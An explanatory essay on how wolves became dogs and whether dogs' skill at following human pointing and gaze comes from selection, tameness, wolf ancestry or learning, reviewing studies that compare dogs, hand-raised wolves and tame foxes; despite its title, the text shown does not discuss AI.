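# Dogs' skill at reading and influencing people, and what it suggests about AI selected by user approval

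## How wolves became dogs, and what selection means here

Dogs descend from grey wolves and were the first animals that people domesticated. They follow human gestures, look to people for help and make faces that people find appealing. Many researchers attribute these traits to domestication, while others attribute them to inheritance from wolves, learning, or simply tameness.

A biscuit has rolled under a cupboard, and a woman points at it. Her dog looks at her hand, goes where she is pointing, can't reach the biscuit, and looks up at her. She fetches a broom. The dog *read* her when her gesture changed what it did, and *influenced* her when its look changed what she did. Neither description assumes anything about what the dog meant. The look could have been a request, a habit that had been rewarded before, or just where a dog turns its head when it is stuck. Reading can also happen without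 influencing, and influencing with almost no reading. A crow that leaves the field when the farmer lifts a gun reads people very well but doesn't get them to do anything for it, while a newborn baby reads almost nothing but has a large effect on what its family does. So evidence that dogs are good at one is not yet evidence that they are good at the other, and the two skills could have quite different histories.

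### When, and from which wolves

Estimates of when dogs arose have ranged from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) attributes this wide range to two problems. First, genetic dating is imprecise. Researchers count the differences between dog and wolf DNA and convert them into years using an assumed mutation rate, so any error in the rate causes an error in the date. This method also dates the split between the two lineages, which could have happened long before people lived with dogs. Second, the bones of the earliest dogs may have had no visible feature that distinguished them from wolf bones.

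People have mistaken the bones of Ice Age wolves for those of early dogs. Galeta and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological evidence for early dog domestication in the European Pleistocene*, described Ice Age skulls that were shorter than those of wolves from the same region, with a wider palate and braincase, and argued that these animals could be in the process of becoming dogs. But geneticists have since sequenced several of the best-known candidates for very early dogs, from Goyet in Belgium (about 34,000 years old), Razboinichya Cave in the Altai (33,000) and Předmostí in Czechia (28,500). All were wolves from populations that later died out.

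The securely identified dogs are younger. Marsh and colleagues sequenced a dog from Pınarbaşı in Türkiye that lived 15,800 years ago, and another from Gough's Cave in England that lived 14,300 years ago. Before that, the oldest dog confirmed from its nuclear genome was about 10,900 years old. Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, added a 14,200-year-old dog from Kesslerloch in Switzerland, and found it already closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones. Dogs had therefore split into regional populations by then. Because that takes time, the team thinks it reasonable to put domestication several millennia earlier. They also place the probable origin of dogs within the Late Glacial period, which began around 23,000 years ago. Together these results suggest that dogs were domesticated very roughly 23,000 to 16,000 years ago, though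 the older limit is less certain.

Dogs are genetically closest to Late Glacial wolves from eastern Eurasia, although the oldest bones that look like dogs come from Europe. Some dogs, especially in Southwest Asia and Africa, also carry ancestry from a western wolf population. Bergström and colleagues repeat an earlier estimate of about half for Southwest Asian dogs of the first farming period, whereas Marsh and colleagues found at most 19%, in a 7,000-year-old dog from Israel. This ancestry could come from a second domestication, but Marsh and colleagues think it more likely that existing dogs mated with local wolves. Bergström and colleagues say that their data cannot settle where, or how many times, domestication happened.

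Nobody can observe the wolves that dogs descended from, and today's wolves are a doubtful substitute. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that a living wild population has been evolving for as long as its domestic relatives have since the two split. This problem affects every experiment that compares dogs with modern wolves.

### What counts as domestication

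Traditional definitions count an animal as domestic if people manage its feeding, safety and breeding. A pedigree spaniel fits, but village dogs do not, because they live loose around settlements, feed largely on what people leave and find their own mates. Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that 76 to 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control, and a definition of "domestic animal" that excludes most dogs is flawed. Such a definition also fits ordinary house cats poorly, since they come and go and choose their own mates.

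Lord and colleagues propose dropping control from the definition. They define domestication as evolution in response to an "anthropogenic niche", meaning an environment that human activity has created. A population is *domestic* once it can no longer sustain itself outside that niche, because deaths outnumber births wherever people are absent. By this definition, village dogs are domestic whether or not they have owners. Dingoes are not, because they descend from domestic dogs but have evolved to live without people. House cats mostly qualify as domestic too. In one study, camera traps ran for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, and photographed cats only at farms still in use. The exception is Australia, where cats keep up their numbers even in the Gibson Desert. Lord and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the cat's usual competitors.

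Spengler and Oliveira (2026) challenge that exception in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*. They note that cats were often seen deep in the forests of upstate New York until coyotes recovered there, but are now rare. By the Lord definition, they argue, conserving coyotes makes cats more domestic, though the cats themselves haven't changed. They also find it odd that horses don't count as domestic at all because some herds survive without people. The cat example is weaker than it sounds, since seeing cats in a forest doesn't establish that they were breeding enough there to sustain their numbers. But Spengler and Oliveira seem right that whether a population *could* survive without people depends on the other species around it as well as on the animal itself.

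The objection weakens the proposed test for being domestic much more than it weakens the account of the process. Spengler and Oliveira themselves reject definitions based on control and usefulness, and agree that domestication is evolution. Researchers in the wider field still disagree about whether evolutionary change in a population living with people counts as domestication when nobody controls the breeding. For dogs, the answer matters less than knowing who or what did the selecting.

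### Breeders, keepers and rubbish heaps

Charles Darwin, in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), separated two ways in which people change animals by choosing among them. In *methodical selection* a breeder has a result in mind and picks parents to get it. Some dog breeders have favoured deformed skeletons in this way, to the point where, as Lord and colleagues note, the dogs rarely produce healthy pups without a vet. (The silver foxes that Soviet researchers bred for tameness are the famous experimental case.)

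In *unconscious selection*, people change a breed without planning to. Darwin's example is a man who keeps pointers. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, with "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed", but the breed changes over the generations. Darwin also reported that good judges thought the setter was a slowly altered spaniel.

Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, write that Darwin took these two processes to be the whole of domestication. They give the house mouse as a counterexample, since it has changed through living in human settlements without anyone selecting the nicer mice. This is *natural selection among animals living near people*, and it can work on dogs as well. Suppose two strays feed at a village dump, and one runs when a person comes within thirty metres while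 the other waits until five. The second dog eats more and, as long as people don't hurt it, probably leaves more pups. If boldness is partly heritable, the next generation will be a bit bolder on average, whether or not any villager likes dogs.

Lord and colleagues regard the split between artificial and natural selection as a false dichotomy, which is reasonable as biology, since inheritance works the same way in both. The distinction is still useful here because it shows where human preferences affect which dogs reproduce. In a pointer keeper's kennel, the dogs he likes best have the pups, while his preferences hardly matter for dogs at the dump.

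It is often impossible to tell afterwards which process was at work. *Morphological and Metric Analysis of Medieval Dog Remains from Wolin, Poland* (2025) describes dogs weighing from about 4 kg to 40 kg in a single medieval town. It could not determine whether the townspeople had bred distinct types on purpose or had bred from their most capable workers and culled the rest.

### Scraps or pups

There are two main accounts of how the first wolves came to live with people, and they start from different kinds of selection.

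In the first, wolves came for the food. Camps leave bones and offal, and a wolf that can stand to be near people gets more of it. Its calmer offspring do well for the same reason, and after enough generations a population lives around camps and breeds mostly within itself. People only have to put up with the wolves. Other species have taken this route, which researchers call the commensal pathway. Lord and colleagues give the example of the chicken. Dry rice farming attracted the red junglefowl, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of people's diets.

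In the second account, people took pups from dens and raised them. Raising one wolf doesn't change the population. For that to happen, hand-raised wolves must have stayed around as adults and bred mostly with each other, and people must have continued to keep the ones they could live with and drive off or kill the others. From the start, this is unconscious selection, and it matters which wolves people like.

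The physical evidence fits either account. Chemical traces in the bones at Pınarbaşı indicate that the dogs there ate food from the water, and the site is full of small fish that people had probably netted. Marsh and colleagues conclude that people were feeding the dogs "directly or indirectly", and the two accounts disagree more or less only about which it was. Those dogs also lived well after domestication had begun. There are hints that people kept wolves. Researchers had proposed that a 13,700-year-old animal from Goyet was a dog because it was small and its remains bore red stains and marks of human handling. Bergström and colleagues found that its ancestry was entirely wolf, but added that genes can't rule out a tame wolf. The Greek news site Enikos, in *Ανατροπή στην ιστορία* (2026), reported wolf remains from an isolated Swedish island as a sign of complicated dealings between people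 and wolves. Those remains are only 3,000 to 5,000 years old, and dogs had existed for ten thousand years by then. Both accounts could also be true, since pups from wolves that already hung around camps would have been the easiest to find and quite possibly the easiest to raise.

### How much variety came before the kennel clubs

According to *Dog domestication, from the fierce to the feisty* (2025), the usual account is that Victorian breeders created most of the diversity among dogs, including large round eyes, short snouts and floppy ears. In *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology*, Evin and colleagues (2025) tested this account for skulls by building three-dimensional models of 643 skulls from the past 50,000 years and comparing their size and shape. Will Dunham of Reuters reported that the sample included 281 ancient dogs, 158 modern dogs, 118 ancient wolves and 86 modern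 wolves.

The first skulls with a recognisable dog shape come from Veretye in Russia and are about 11,000 years old. In a University of Exeter release, Evin says that the first detectable reduction in skull size dates to between 9,700 and 8,700 years ago, and that skulls became more varied in shape from about 8,200 years ago and in size from about 7,700. By the time of the first farmers, dog skulls already showed half as much variety as today's and twice as much as the Ice Age specimens. None of the early skulls resembles that of a bulldog or a borzoi, so modern breeders added the extreme forms.

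None of the Ice Age skulls in the sample looked like a dog's, although dogs certainly existed by 15,800 years ago. This may be partly because few skulls of that age survive and many are in pieces. But it also fits a long early period in which dogs differed from wolves in ancestry, and perhaps in behaviour, before their skulls changed much.

The causes of the early variety are harder to identify. Evin told Dunham that people selected dogs for hunting, herding, guarding and pulling sledges. *The diverse and distinctive forms of domestic dogs*, Beckwith's summary of the same work, also lists changes in environment and food. Skull shape alone cannot separate these causes or show whether a dog followed a pointing finger. The finding does rule out the idea that dogs were uniform and barely altered until pedigree breeding began.

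### Adaptation, by-product or learned skill

The cupboard dog's look up at a person is an *adaptation* for getting help if looking at people spread because dogs that did it got more help and so left more pups. It is a *by-product* if it spread because it came with another trait that was under selection. For instance, calmer dogs might look at faces for longer merely because faces don't frighten them. It is a *learned skill* if each dog picks it up during its own life because looking has brought it help.

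Learning is the easiest of these to test. A learned skill should grow with experience, be weak in young pups and in dogs that have had little to do with people, and turn up in wolves that people have raised the same way. If pups manage it with hardly any practice and equally well-socialised wolves do not, learning alone won't do as an explanation. (It can still be part of one, since animals can inherit a readiness to learn.)

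That result would be consistent with both adaptation and by-product. To distinguish them, a researcher could breed animals for tameness alone. If the skill appeared anyway, that would favour the by-product explanation. Support for adaptation would have to come from equally tame dogs that differ in the skill, with the more skilled ones surviving or breeding better because of it. Nobody can run that comparison on Ice Age dogs, and the skill's present benefits are weak evidence of why it evolved. Lord and colleagues describe a similar problem in farming. Large grains are useful to farmers, but measurements of ancient grain suggest that size increased because seedlings were competing with each other, not because anyone selected for yield.

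The same caution applies to three words that are easy to run together when the subject is a well-loved animal.

*Appeal* is how much people like an animal, for whatever reason. A round face, good manners and an owner's fond memories all count towards it.

*Usefulness* here means how much an animal helps people achieve their goals, regardless of how much they like it. Laurent Frantz, one of the leaders of the Marsh study, suggests in *Oldest dog DNA in world discovered*, from the Bavarian natural history collections (SNSB), that early dogs may have served as an alarm system. A dog that does this well is equally useful whether or not its owner likes it.

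*Care elicitation* is getting people to give food, protection or attention. About 14,300 years ago, people at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany buried a dog with two humans. The dog had been so ill that it could not have survived without prolonged nursing, so it received care whether or not it had done any work.

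## How dogs and wolves compare at following human gestures and gaze

Most of the evidence that dogs read people better than wolves do comes from the *object-choice test*. A person hides food in one of two containers and signals which one holds it, and the animal chooses. Some teams have found that dogs do better on this test, some that wolves do, and some that the two do equally well. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different gestures and tested animals of different ages and upbringings.

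### How the test works

Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009) ran a fairly typical version of the pointing test in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*. An experimenter stood behind two plastic bowls about 1.5 metres apart, while a handler held the animal on a leash 2.5 metres away.

1. In four warm-up trials, the experimenter drops food into a bowl while the animal watches, and the handler lets it go and eat. Animals that won't choose a bowl or won't eat drop out here.
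2. In a real trial, the experimenter turns away, puts food in one bowl out of sight, and sets both bowls down.
3. She gets the animal to look at her, calling its name or clapping if she has to. She points at the bowl with the food for one second and returns her hand to her chest.
4. The handler lets go. If the animal goes to the right bowl, it eats the food. If it goes to the wrong one, it gets nothing.

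The food changes sides in a random order, so an animal that always goes left will be right about half the time.

An animal might also find the food by smell. To prevent this, researchers rub both bowls with food beforehand. To check that it worked, they run some trials in which the experimenter gives no signal. Gácsi and colleagues did both with six adult wolves, which did no better than chance when they got no signal.

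A less obvious problem is that a handler who can see the answer may unintentionally lean towards it or slacken the leash on that side. Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication*, dealt with this by blindfolding the handlers until they released the dog. Gácsi's handlers faced the experimenter and could have seen her pointing, which makes those results a bit less secure, though dogs and wolves had the same chance to pick up a hint.

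The test can also teach the skill it is meant to measure, since an animal that follows the point gets food. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs?*, note that some studies gave an animal more than 100 rewarded trials with a single gesture. In their own work, dogs that couldn't at first follow a glance or a pointed elbow learned to do so within ten trials. The first trial is the best check, because the animal has not yet been rewarded for following that gesture.

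The test's difficulty depends a lot on the gesture. In a *proximal* point, the fingertip comes close to the bowl, about 30 cm away in Gácsi's version, while in a *distal* point it stays more than 50 cm away. A point is *momentary* if the arm goes back down before the animal is allowed to move. If the arm stays up near the bowl, an animal can succeed just by walking to the hand. With a momentary distal point, it can't do this and has to remember where the hand was pointing.

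### How often luck looks like skill

An animal that guesses between two containers is right half the time on average, but in a short test it will sometimes do much better. Researchers usually count a score as better than luck if guessing would produce one at least that high less than 5% of the time. In a 20-trial test, a guessing animal gets 14 or more right 5.8% of the time and 15 or more right 2.1% of the time, so an animal needs at least 15 to beat luck by this standard. It needs at least nine in a ten-trial test and all six in a six-trial test.

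Failing to reach this threshold is weak evidence that an animal lacks the skill. An animal that follows pointing 70% of the time in the long run will score 15 or more out of 20 only about 42% of the time. An animal can also pass by luck. If 20 animals all guess, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. Comparisons between species therefore rest mainly on group averages, and groups of hand-raised wolves are always small.

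### Dogs, wolves and a fence

*The domestication of social cognition in dogs* (Hare, Brown and colleagues, 2002) started the argument. It first compared 11 dogs with 11 chimpanzees. The experimenter reached towards the container with food, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine dogs used these cues to find the food, but only two chimpanzees did.

The researchers then tested seven adult dogs and seven adult wolves, all raised by people, with three signals. The experimenter looked at the correct container and tapped it, looked at it and pointed, or pointed while looking at the animal. As a group, the dogs beat chance with all three signals and the wolves only with the look and point, though the wolves also beat chance when the researchers pooled the three signals. Every dog passed individually on at least one signal, and no wolf passed on any. It is odd that the wolves failed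 with the look and tap, which should be at least as easy as the look and point, but with only seven wolves this may just be noise.

The team ran two more experiments to narrow down the cause. In a memory game, five dogs and five wolves saw where a person put the food and had to wait before choosing. They did equally well, so the wolves were not simply bad at finding food that a person had handled. The other experiment tested 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks. Some lived with families, and others lived with their litter in a kennel and saw people for only a few minutes a day. The two groups did not differ, and older puppies did no better than younger ones. However, the team reports individual results for only six puppies from each group. Three of the family puppies and five of the kennel puppies passed the look-and-point test. Only a large effect of upbringing would have shown up in numbers this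 small.

A bigger problem with the comparison between adult dogs and wolves is that the dogs took the test indoors with nothing between them and the experimenter, while the wolves took it outdoors through a fence, as Udell and colleagues point out.

The same three researchers had already studied this in *Wolves outperform dogs in following human social cues* (2008). Their wolves were thoroughly used to people and had daily contact with them as adults. Faunalytics' *What Separates Dogs from Wolves?* summarises the results. Each animal had ten trials. Wolves tested outdoors and pet dogs tested indoors did better than chance, but most pet dogs tested outdoors and most shelter dogs tested indoors failed. In a second experiment, pet dogs behind a fence also failed. Udell and colleagues say the fence lowered the pet dogs' scores by about as much as Hare's wolves had scored below Hare's dogs.

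So a fence could have produced all of Hare's result, but it is harder to say that it did, because wolves in a sanctuary may be more used to dealing with people through a fence than pets are. Differences in familiarity also weaken the claim in the 2008 paper's title. Wolves that live outdoors are at home there, whereas a pet dog in a field has many smells to distract it, so testing both in the same place was not necessarily fair. The wolves did clearly better than shelter dogs and than pets tested outdoors, but pet dogs tested indoors also succeeded.

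Gácsi and colleagues also object that the pointing arm in the 2008 study was still visible when the animals chose, which makes the test easier, although Udell's team called the gesture a momentary distal point. They think the clicker, a device whose sound tells a trained animal that food is coming, probably affected the scores too. These objections weaken the claim that wolves can follow the hardest kind of point, but they don't explain why so many dogs failed under the same procedure.

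### A gap that closes with age

Gácsi's team tried to settle the question by testing dogs and wolves at three ages. People had taken all the wolves from their mothers within ten days of birth, bottle-fed them, and kept them at home for at least three or four months. The wolves met strangers regularly and showed no fear of the experimenter.

At eight weeks, the pups faced the easier proximal point. Wolves chose correctly 66% of the time and dogs 61%, which is no real difference. But only nine of the 13 wolf pups could complete the test, even with a second attempt a week later, so the 66% describes the more manageable wolves. Several of the others would not stay at the starting point, or did not go to the right bowl even after seeing the food go in. The dogs' score did not quite beat chance, since there were only seven dogs.

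At four months, seven wolves and seven pet dogs had 14 trials each with the momentary distal point. Only the dogs did better than chance. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.049, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if the species were equally good at the task). This is weak evidence on its own, but Gácsi and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same result at this age.

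The gap was gone among adults. Eight wolves and eight pet dogs had 20 trials each with the same distal pointing gesture, and both groups beat chance with almost identical average scores. This is impressive for the wolves because, unlike the dogs, they had lived in packs in large enclosures since they were a few months old. It is unclear when they caught up, because the study tested no wolves between four months and adulthood, and the adults were four and a half years old on average.

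The wolves took longer than the dogs to meet the experimenter's eye at every age, and they struggled more on the leash. The eight-week-old wolves also bit their handlers more than the dog puppies did. Among the adult wolves, those that looked at the experimenter sooner chose correctly more often (the correlation between delay and success was −0.86, though from only seven animals). The experimenter never pointed until the animal was looking at her, so the four-month-old wolves chose at random even though they had seen the gesture.

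Raising dogs and wolves the same way does not fully remove the effect of rearing. Young canids have a sensitive period in which they readily accept other species as companions, and Udell and colleagues put it at about three weeks in wolves and 16 weeks in dogs. A month of identical care will therefore affect a dog more than a wolf. They also criticise a related project in which hand-raised wolves moved to an enclosure at four months and then saw their caregivers once or twice a week, while the dogs stayed in human homes. Any difference that appears after the move could be due to the animals' daily lives as much as their species.

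### Puppies that have not yet gone to a home

One way round this problem is to give the wolves more human contact than the dogs, as Hannah Salomons, Brian Hare and others did in the largest comparison so far, published in 2021. According to Scientific American's *Wolves Raised by Humans Can't Understand People like Dogs Can*, they tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies between five and 18 weeks old. The dogs were Labrador and golden retrievers in training as service dogs, and lived with their mothers and littermates for their first weeks. The wolves had lived with human carers since they were 10 or 11 days old, and people slept beside them.

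The species did not differ on tests of memory or self-control, but the dogs did better when the experimenter pointed at the right bowl or put a marker by it. The magazine reports that the dogs were "twice as likely" to go to the right place, but the scores are closer than that suggests. *Response to Hansen Wheat et al* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the 13 youngest dogs, which averaged 7.6 weeks old and had not yet left their litters. They chose correctly 70.5% of the time with pointing and 85.9% with the marker. Only five wolves were as young, so the team also used 13 wolves aged about 12 weeks, which scored 57.7% with pointing and 56.4% with the marker.

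The marker result is strong. A gap of almost 30 percentage points is very unlikely to be luck, and all 13 dogs chose correctly on their first marker trial. The pointing result is weaker. It just reaches significance (p = 0.048), and only because the team used a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only if it goes the way the researchers predicted. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10. But Salomons and colleagues cite other evidence that dogs this young can follow a point. In a study without wolves, about 70% of 375 puppies from the same population, averaging 8.5 weeks old, chose correctly on the first trial.

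Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, reanalysed the 2021 data and disagreed with the original conclusion. They noted that 18 of the 31 dogs in the pointing test had already gone to live with families, while the rest were still with their litters. Only the dogs living with families were significantly better than the wolves at following a point. They took this as evidence that the move to a home made the difference.

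This doesn't follow. The younger dogs also scored higher than the wolves, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant. Evidence that moving into a home matters would have to come from a difference between the two groups of dogs, and they didn't differ on pointing. With the marker, the puppies still in their litters did better than those in homes. Salomons and colleagues seem right that life with a family does not explain the gap between dogs and wolves.

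Hansen Wheat's other, more serious objection is that the dog puppies were about 30 times more willing to approach an unfamiliar person, and choosing a bowl means walking towards one. The researchers had also tried to test 12 more wolves, but got no data because the animals were too nervous around strangers. To see whether species or willingness to approach better explained the results, Hansen Wheat and colleagues compared statistical models by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra variables and is better when lower. A model that used only willingness to approach scored 404.25, and one that used only species scored 404.75. This difference is too small to favour either explanation, and Salomons and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate the two statistically.

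They instead use the experiment's design to argue that fear doesn't explain which bowl a wolf chose. Both bowls were the same distance from the experimenter, so a frightened wolf had to approach her either way. Every animal had also passed the memory test, which involved the same approach. In another check, the best strategy was to avoid the bowl nearer the experimenter, and the wolves showed no tendency to do so. The puppies weren't simply drawn to the hand either, as they touched it in only two of 55 correct pointing trials.

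These checks make it unlikely that the wolves understood the gesture but were afraid to go to the bowl. They don't rule out that fear of a stranger made the pups take in less of what her hand was doing. Such fear would matter less in a memory test, because a pup can watch the food instead. Repeating the gesture test with a familiar experimenter would help show whether fear had this effect.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to dogs in general. Angie Johnston, a Boston College researcher who was not involved in the study, wondered whether generations of breeding for service work had widened the gap between the dogs and wolves. Salomons replied that earlier comparisons had found little difference between service dogs and household pets.

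### Following a person's eyes

People also show where things are by looking at them. An animal can respond by looking in the same direction or by using the person's gaze to choose between two bowls. Choosing a bowl is harder in one respect, because the animal has to connect the gaze with the food.

Dogs are not very good at choosing by a person's gaze alone. In Hare's study, puppies as a group beat chance when the experimenter turned his head and stared at the right bowl, but they did much better when he also pointed. In Völter's study, adult pet dogs given only a look chose correctly 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. The comparisons with wolves provide almost no evidence about this skill, because Hare's wolves saw a look only together with a point or a tap, and Gácsi's experimenter kept her eyes on the animal while pointing.

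However, wolves can follow a gaze into the distance. Range and Virányi (2011), in *Development of Gaze Following Abilities in Wolves (Canis Lupus)*, tested nine hand-raised wolves several times as they grew up. The experimenter got a wolf to look her in the eye and then turned her head and eyes to one side for ten seconds. In a control trial, she looked at a spot right next to the wolf. At 14 weeks, the youngest age tested, the wolves looked to the side sooner when she had turned that way than in the control trial.

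Each wolf had only one test trial and one control trial at each age, and the results were uneven. Counting only reactions within two seconds, the wolves followed her gaze at 14 and 23 weeks but not at 17 or 20. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on crows and their relatives, calls the wolves' performance very inconsistent and suggests that they may have learned during training to look away after a reward. Range and Virányi think training would have had the opposite effect, since they had rewarded the wolves only for looking into the trainer's eyes.

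A second experiment is harder to explain by training. The wolf stood on one side of a barrier, and the experimenter stood in line with the barrier and looked at the side the wolf could not see. The wolf had to walk round to see what she was looking at. She had put no food on the far side. At four and five months, the wolves showed no clear response. At six months, eight of the nine went round sooner than in a control trial, in which she looked at the wolf's own side. When she later repeated the look to the far side many times, all the wolves soon stopped checking, four of them after a single check.

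Range and Virányi note that dogs, by contrast, do not follow a human gaze into the distance, even though they can use gaze in object-choice tests. Wolves might be better at this, but the evidence comes from separate experiments, and these wolves were trained daily to make eye contact. Well-socialised wolves do at least pay attention to where people are looking, so their trouble with pointing at four months can't come from a general indifference to human attention.

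### "Over there" or "that one"

A dog that goes to the correct bowl, on its left, may understand that the gesture refers to the bowl, or it may take the gesture as an instruction to go left. Researchers can't tell which from the dog's choice alone, because both interpretations lead it to the same bowl.

Völter and colleagues tried to separate them by recording where dogs look. Twenty pet dogs wore goggles with two cameras, one filming the right eye and the other the scene in front. Their owners had spent weeks getting them used to the equipment. In every trial, the experimenter called the dog's name and looked at it, then gave one of four signals or none. There were six trials of each. One signal was a fake throw, in which she pretended to throw a ball towards the correct bowl but hid the ball behind her back. If dogs only take a direction from a gesture, the fake throw should work about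 as well as a point.

| Signal | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Point and look | 72% |
| Point only | 64% |
| Look only | 57% |
| Fake throw | 50% |
| No signal | 42% |

The dogs chose the correct bowl more often than chance only after the two signals that included a point. The fake throw shifted their gaze towards the correct side about as far as pointing did, but they seldom went on to look at the bowl. After a point combined with a look, their gaze moved from the hand to the bowl much more often. Dogs chose the correct bowl 72% of the time when they had looked at it during the signal, compared with 54% when they hadn't.

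So dogs get something more specific from a point than a push toward one side, but it is less certain that they understand that the gesture refers to something. The experimenter held her point for three seconds with her hand 15 to 30 cm from the bowl, whereas in the fake throw her hand went straight back behind her. A dog that watched the hand and then looked at whatever was closest to it would produce much the same pattern. A ball also gives a dog another reason to look elsewhere. A fairer comparison would be a meaningless hand movement that ended in the same place and lasted just as long. The dogs also chose significantly better than after the fake throw only when the experimenter both pointed and looked, not when she only pointed.

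Völter and colleagues describe other experiments with mixed results. In one, a person pointed at one of two toys and the researchers then swapped them. The dogs preferred the place where the person had pointed to the toy. Dogs also sometimes go to a container that a person points at when they know the food is in the other one, which looks like obeying an instruction. But when a person pointed at an empty spot, dogs kept searching there, as if they expected to find something. These results suggest that dogs treat a point as a sign that a place is worth searching, and not just as a direction to move in, but don't understand that the person means a particular object. None of these experiments included wolves, so they can't show whether wolves understand a point differently once they have learned to follow it.

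### What dogs do better

Dogs have the clearest advantage over wolves at about eight weeks old. Retriever puppies still living with their litter are much better at using a marker to find food than wolf pups that have had far more human contact, and they are probably somewhat better at following a pointing gesture. At four months, pet dogs can follow a brief pointing gesture from more than half a metre away, while wolves hand-raised from their first days cannot. As adults, hand-raised wolves that still interact with people follow the same gesture as well as pet dogs. None of the experiments covered here shows that dogs follow gaze alone better than wolves.

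## Where dogs' skill with human gestures comes from

A good explanation of dogs' skill with human gestures has to account for why dogs do better than wolves early in life and why adult wolves that grew up with people also succeed. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which differ mainly over whether evolution changed the skill itself, dogs' fear of people, or little more than the time a puppy has to get used to people.

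### Four explanations

The most direct explanation is that people favoured dogs that followed their signals. Hunting and herding often require a dog to act on a signal from someone far away. If people kept and bred the dogs that did this best, and their pups inherited some of the ability, the skill would have grown over the generations as an adaptation. Kaminski and Nitzschner (2013) defend this view in *Do dogs get the point?*, and *The domestication of social cognition in dogs* reached much the same conclusion in 2002.

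Brian Hare, that earlier study's lead author, and Michael Tomasello later argued that the skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. In their account, wolves already had social skills that they used with each other, but a frightened or hostile animal has little chance to use them with a person. Tame dogs could, so the skill came with tameness and nobody had to select for it. A more ambitious version of the explanation is that tameness allowed dogs to evolve better social skills than wolves have.

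In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, Range and Virányi (2015) place more emphasis on what dogs inherited from wolves. Wolves hunt large animals together, defend a territory together and help to raise each other's pups, so they have to watch their companions closely and tolerate them nearby. Wolves raised by people pay the same kind of attention to people. Range and Virányi conclude that dogs needed no extra selection for attentiveness or tolerance, and only had to lose their fear of people more easily. They call this the Canine Cooperation Hypothesis.

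Udell and colleagues attribute the skill to a dog's experiences during its own life. According to their Two Stage Hypothesis, an animal must first meet people during its sensitive period, so that it accepts them as companions. It must then learn that human hands lead to food and toys, which owners teach unintentionally when they fill a bowl or throw a ball. A dog or wolf that has had both experiences should follow a pointing gesture. Domestication still matters in this account because it lengthened the sensitive period, but it didn't add a new mental ability.

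The table compares what the explanations predict. Their defenders state some of these predictions outright, and the others follow from the premises.

| Explanation | Young puppies | Hand-raised wolves | Tame foxes | Dogs with little human contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for communication | Succeed with little practice | Worse than dogs with the same upbringing | No better than other foxes | Succeed |
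| By-product of tameness | Succeed with little practice | Worse than dogs if fear holds them back | Better than other foxes | Succeed unless afraid |
| Inheritance from wolves | Succeed once used to people | As good as dogs once used to people | No clear prediction | Succeed unless afraid |
| Learning | Weak at first, then improve | As good as dogs after enough early contact and practice | Better only if they have learned more from people | Fail |

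The by-product and wolf-inheritance explanations lead to very similar predictions. In both, dogs inherited wolves' social skills but lost their fear. The explanations differ mostly on whether domestication then made dogs more skilful than wolves.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In the late 1950s, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Testers approached each fox's cage, put a hand inside and offered food. According to Udell and colleagues, only about 3% of the males and 8 to 10% of the females became parents of the next generation. By the sixth generation, four of 213 foxes counted as "domestication elite", meaning they showed no fear or aggression even after repeated handling. After about 30 generations, almost half the pups met that standard. Nobody selected the foxes for following gestures, so the experiment comes close to testing whether that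 skill can arise as a by-product of selection for tameness.

Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes how Hare and colleagues tested fox kits from this line in 2005. Eleven tame kits and 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old, first had several play sessions with the experimenter. They then had 18 trials in which the experimenter pointed and looked at one of two bowls until the animal chose. The kits did as well as the puppies, and they couldn't reliably find the food without a signal. The team also compared tame kits with kits from a line not bred for tameness. Both groups beat chance, but the tame kits did significantly better.

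In another test, the experimenter touched one of two toys in front of a kit's pen and then moved both within reach. The 17 tame kits chose the touched toy more often than chance would predict, while the 17 unselected kits did not. When an object rather than a hand moved the toy, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

The by-product explanation predicts this result, but Kaminski and Nitzschner point out that the hand came close to the right bowl, so a fox could succeed just by going to the hand. Breeders had selected its ancestors for approaching a hand calmly. The toy test also suggests that the hand itself drew the foxes, because the tame kits had an advantage only when a human hand was involved. Gácsi and colleagues found that young wolf pups can follow this easy kind of point too, and the fox kits were never tested on the brief, more distant point on which four-month-old dogs and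 wolves differ.

Udell and colleagues object to the kits' ages. The sensitive period ends by about 45 days in ordinary foxes, but lasted 12 weeks or more in the tame line. The unselected kits were therefore past theirs when testing began, while many of the tame kits probably were not, so the tame kits may have learned more from the same amount of contact with people. This is a good objection to the idea that the tame kits were born with a better understanding of gestures. It weakens the by-product explanation much less, because the longer sensitive period itself resulted from breeding for tameness. If the longer period helped the kits learn about people, selection for tameness still produced the skill, through learning.

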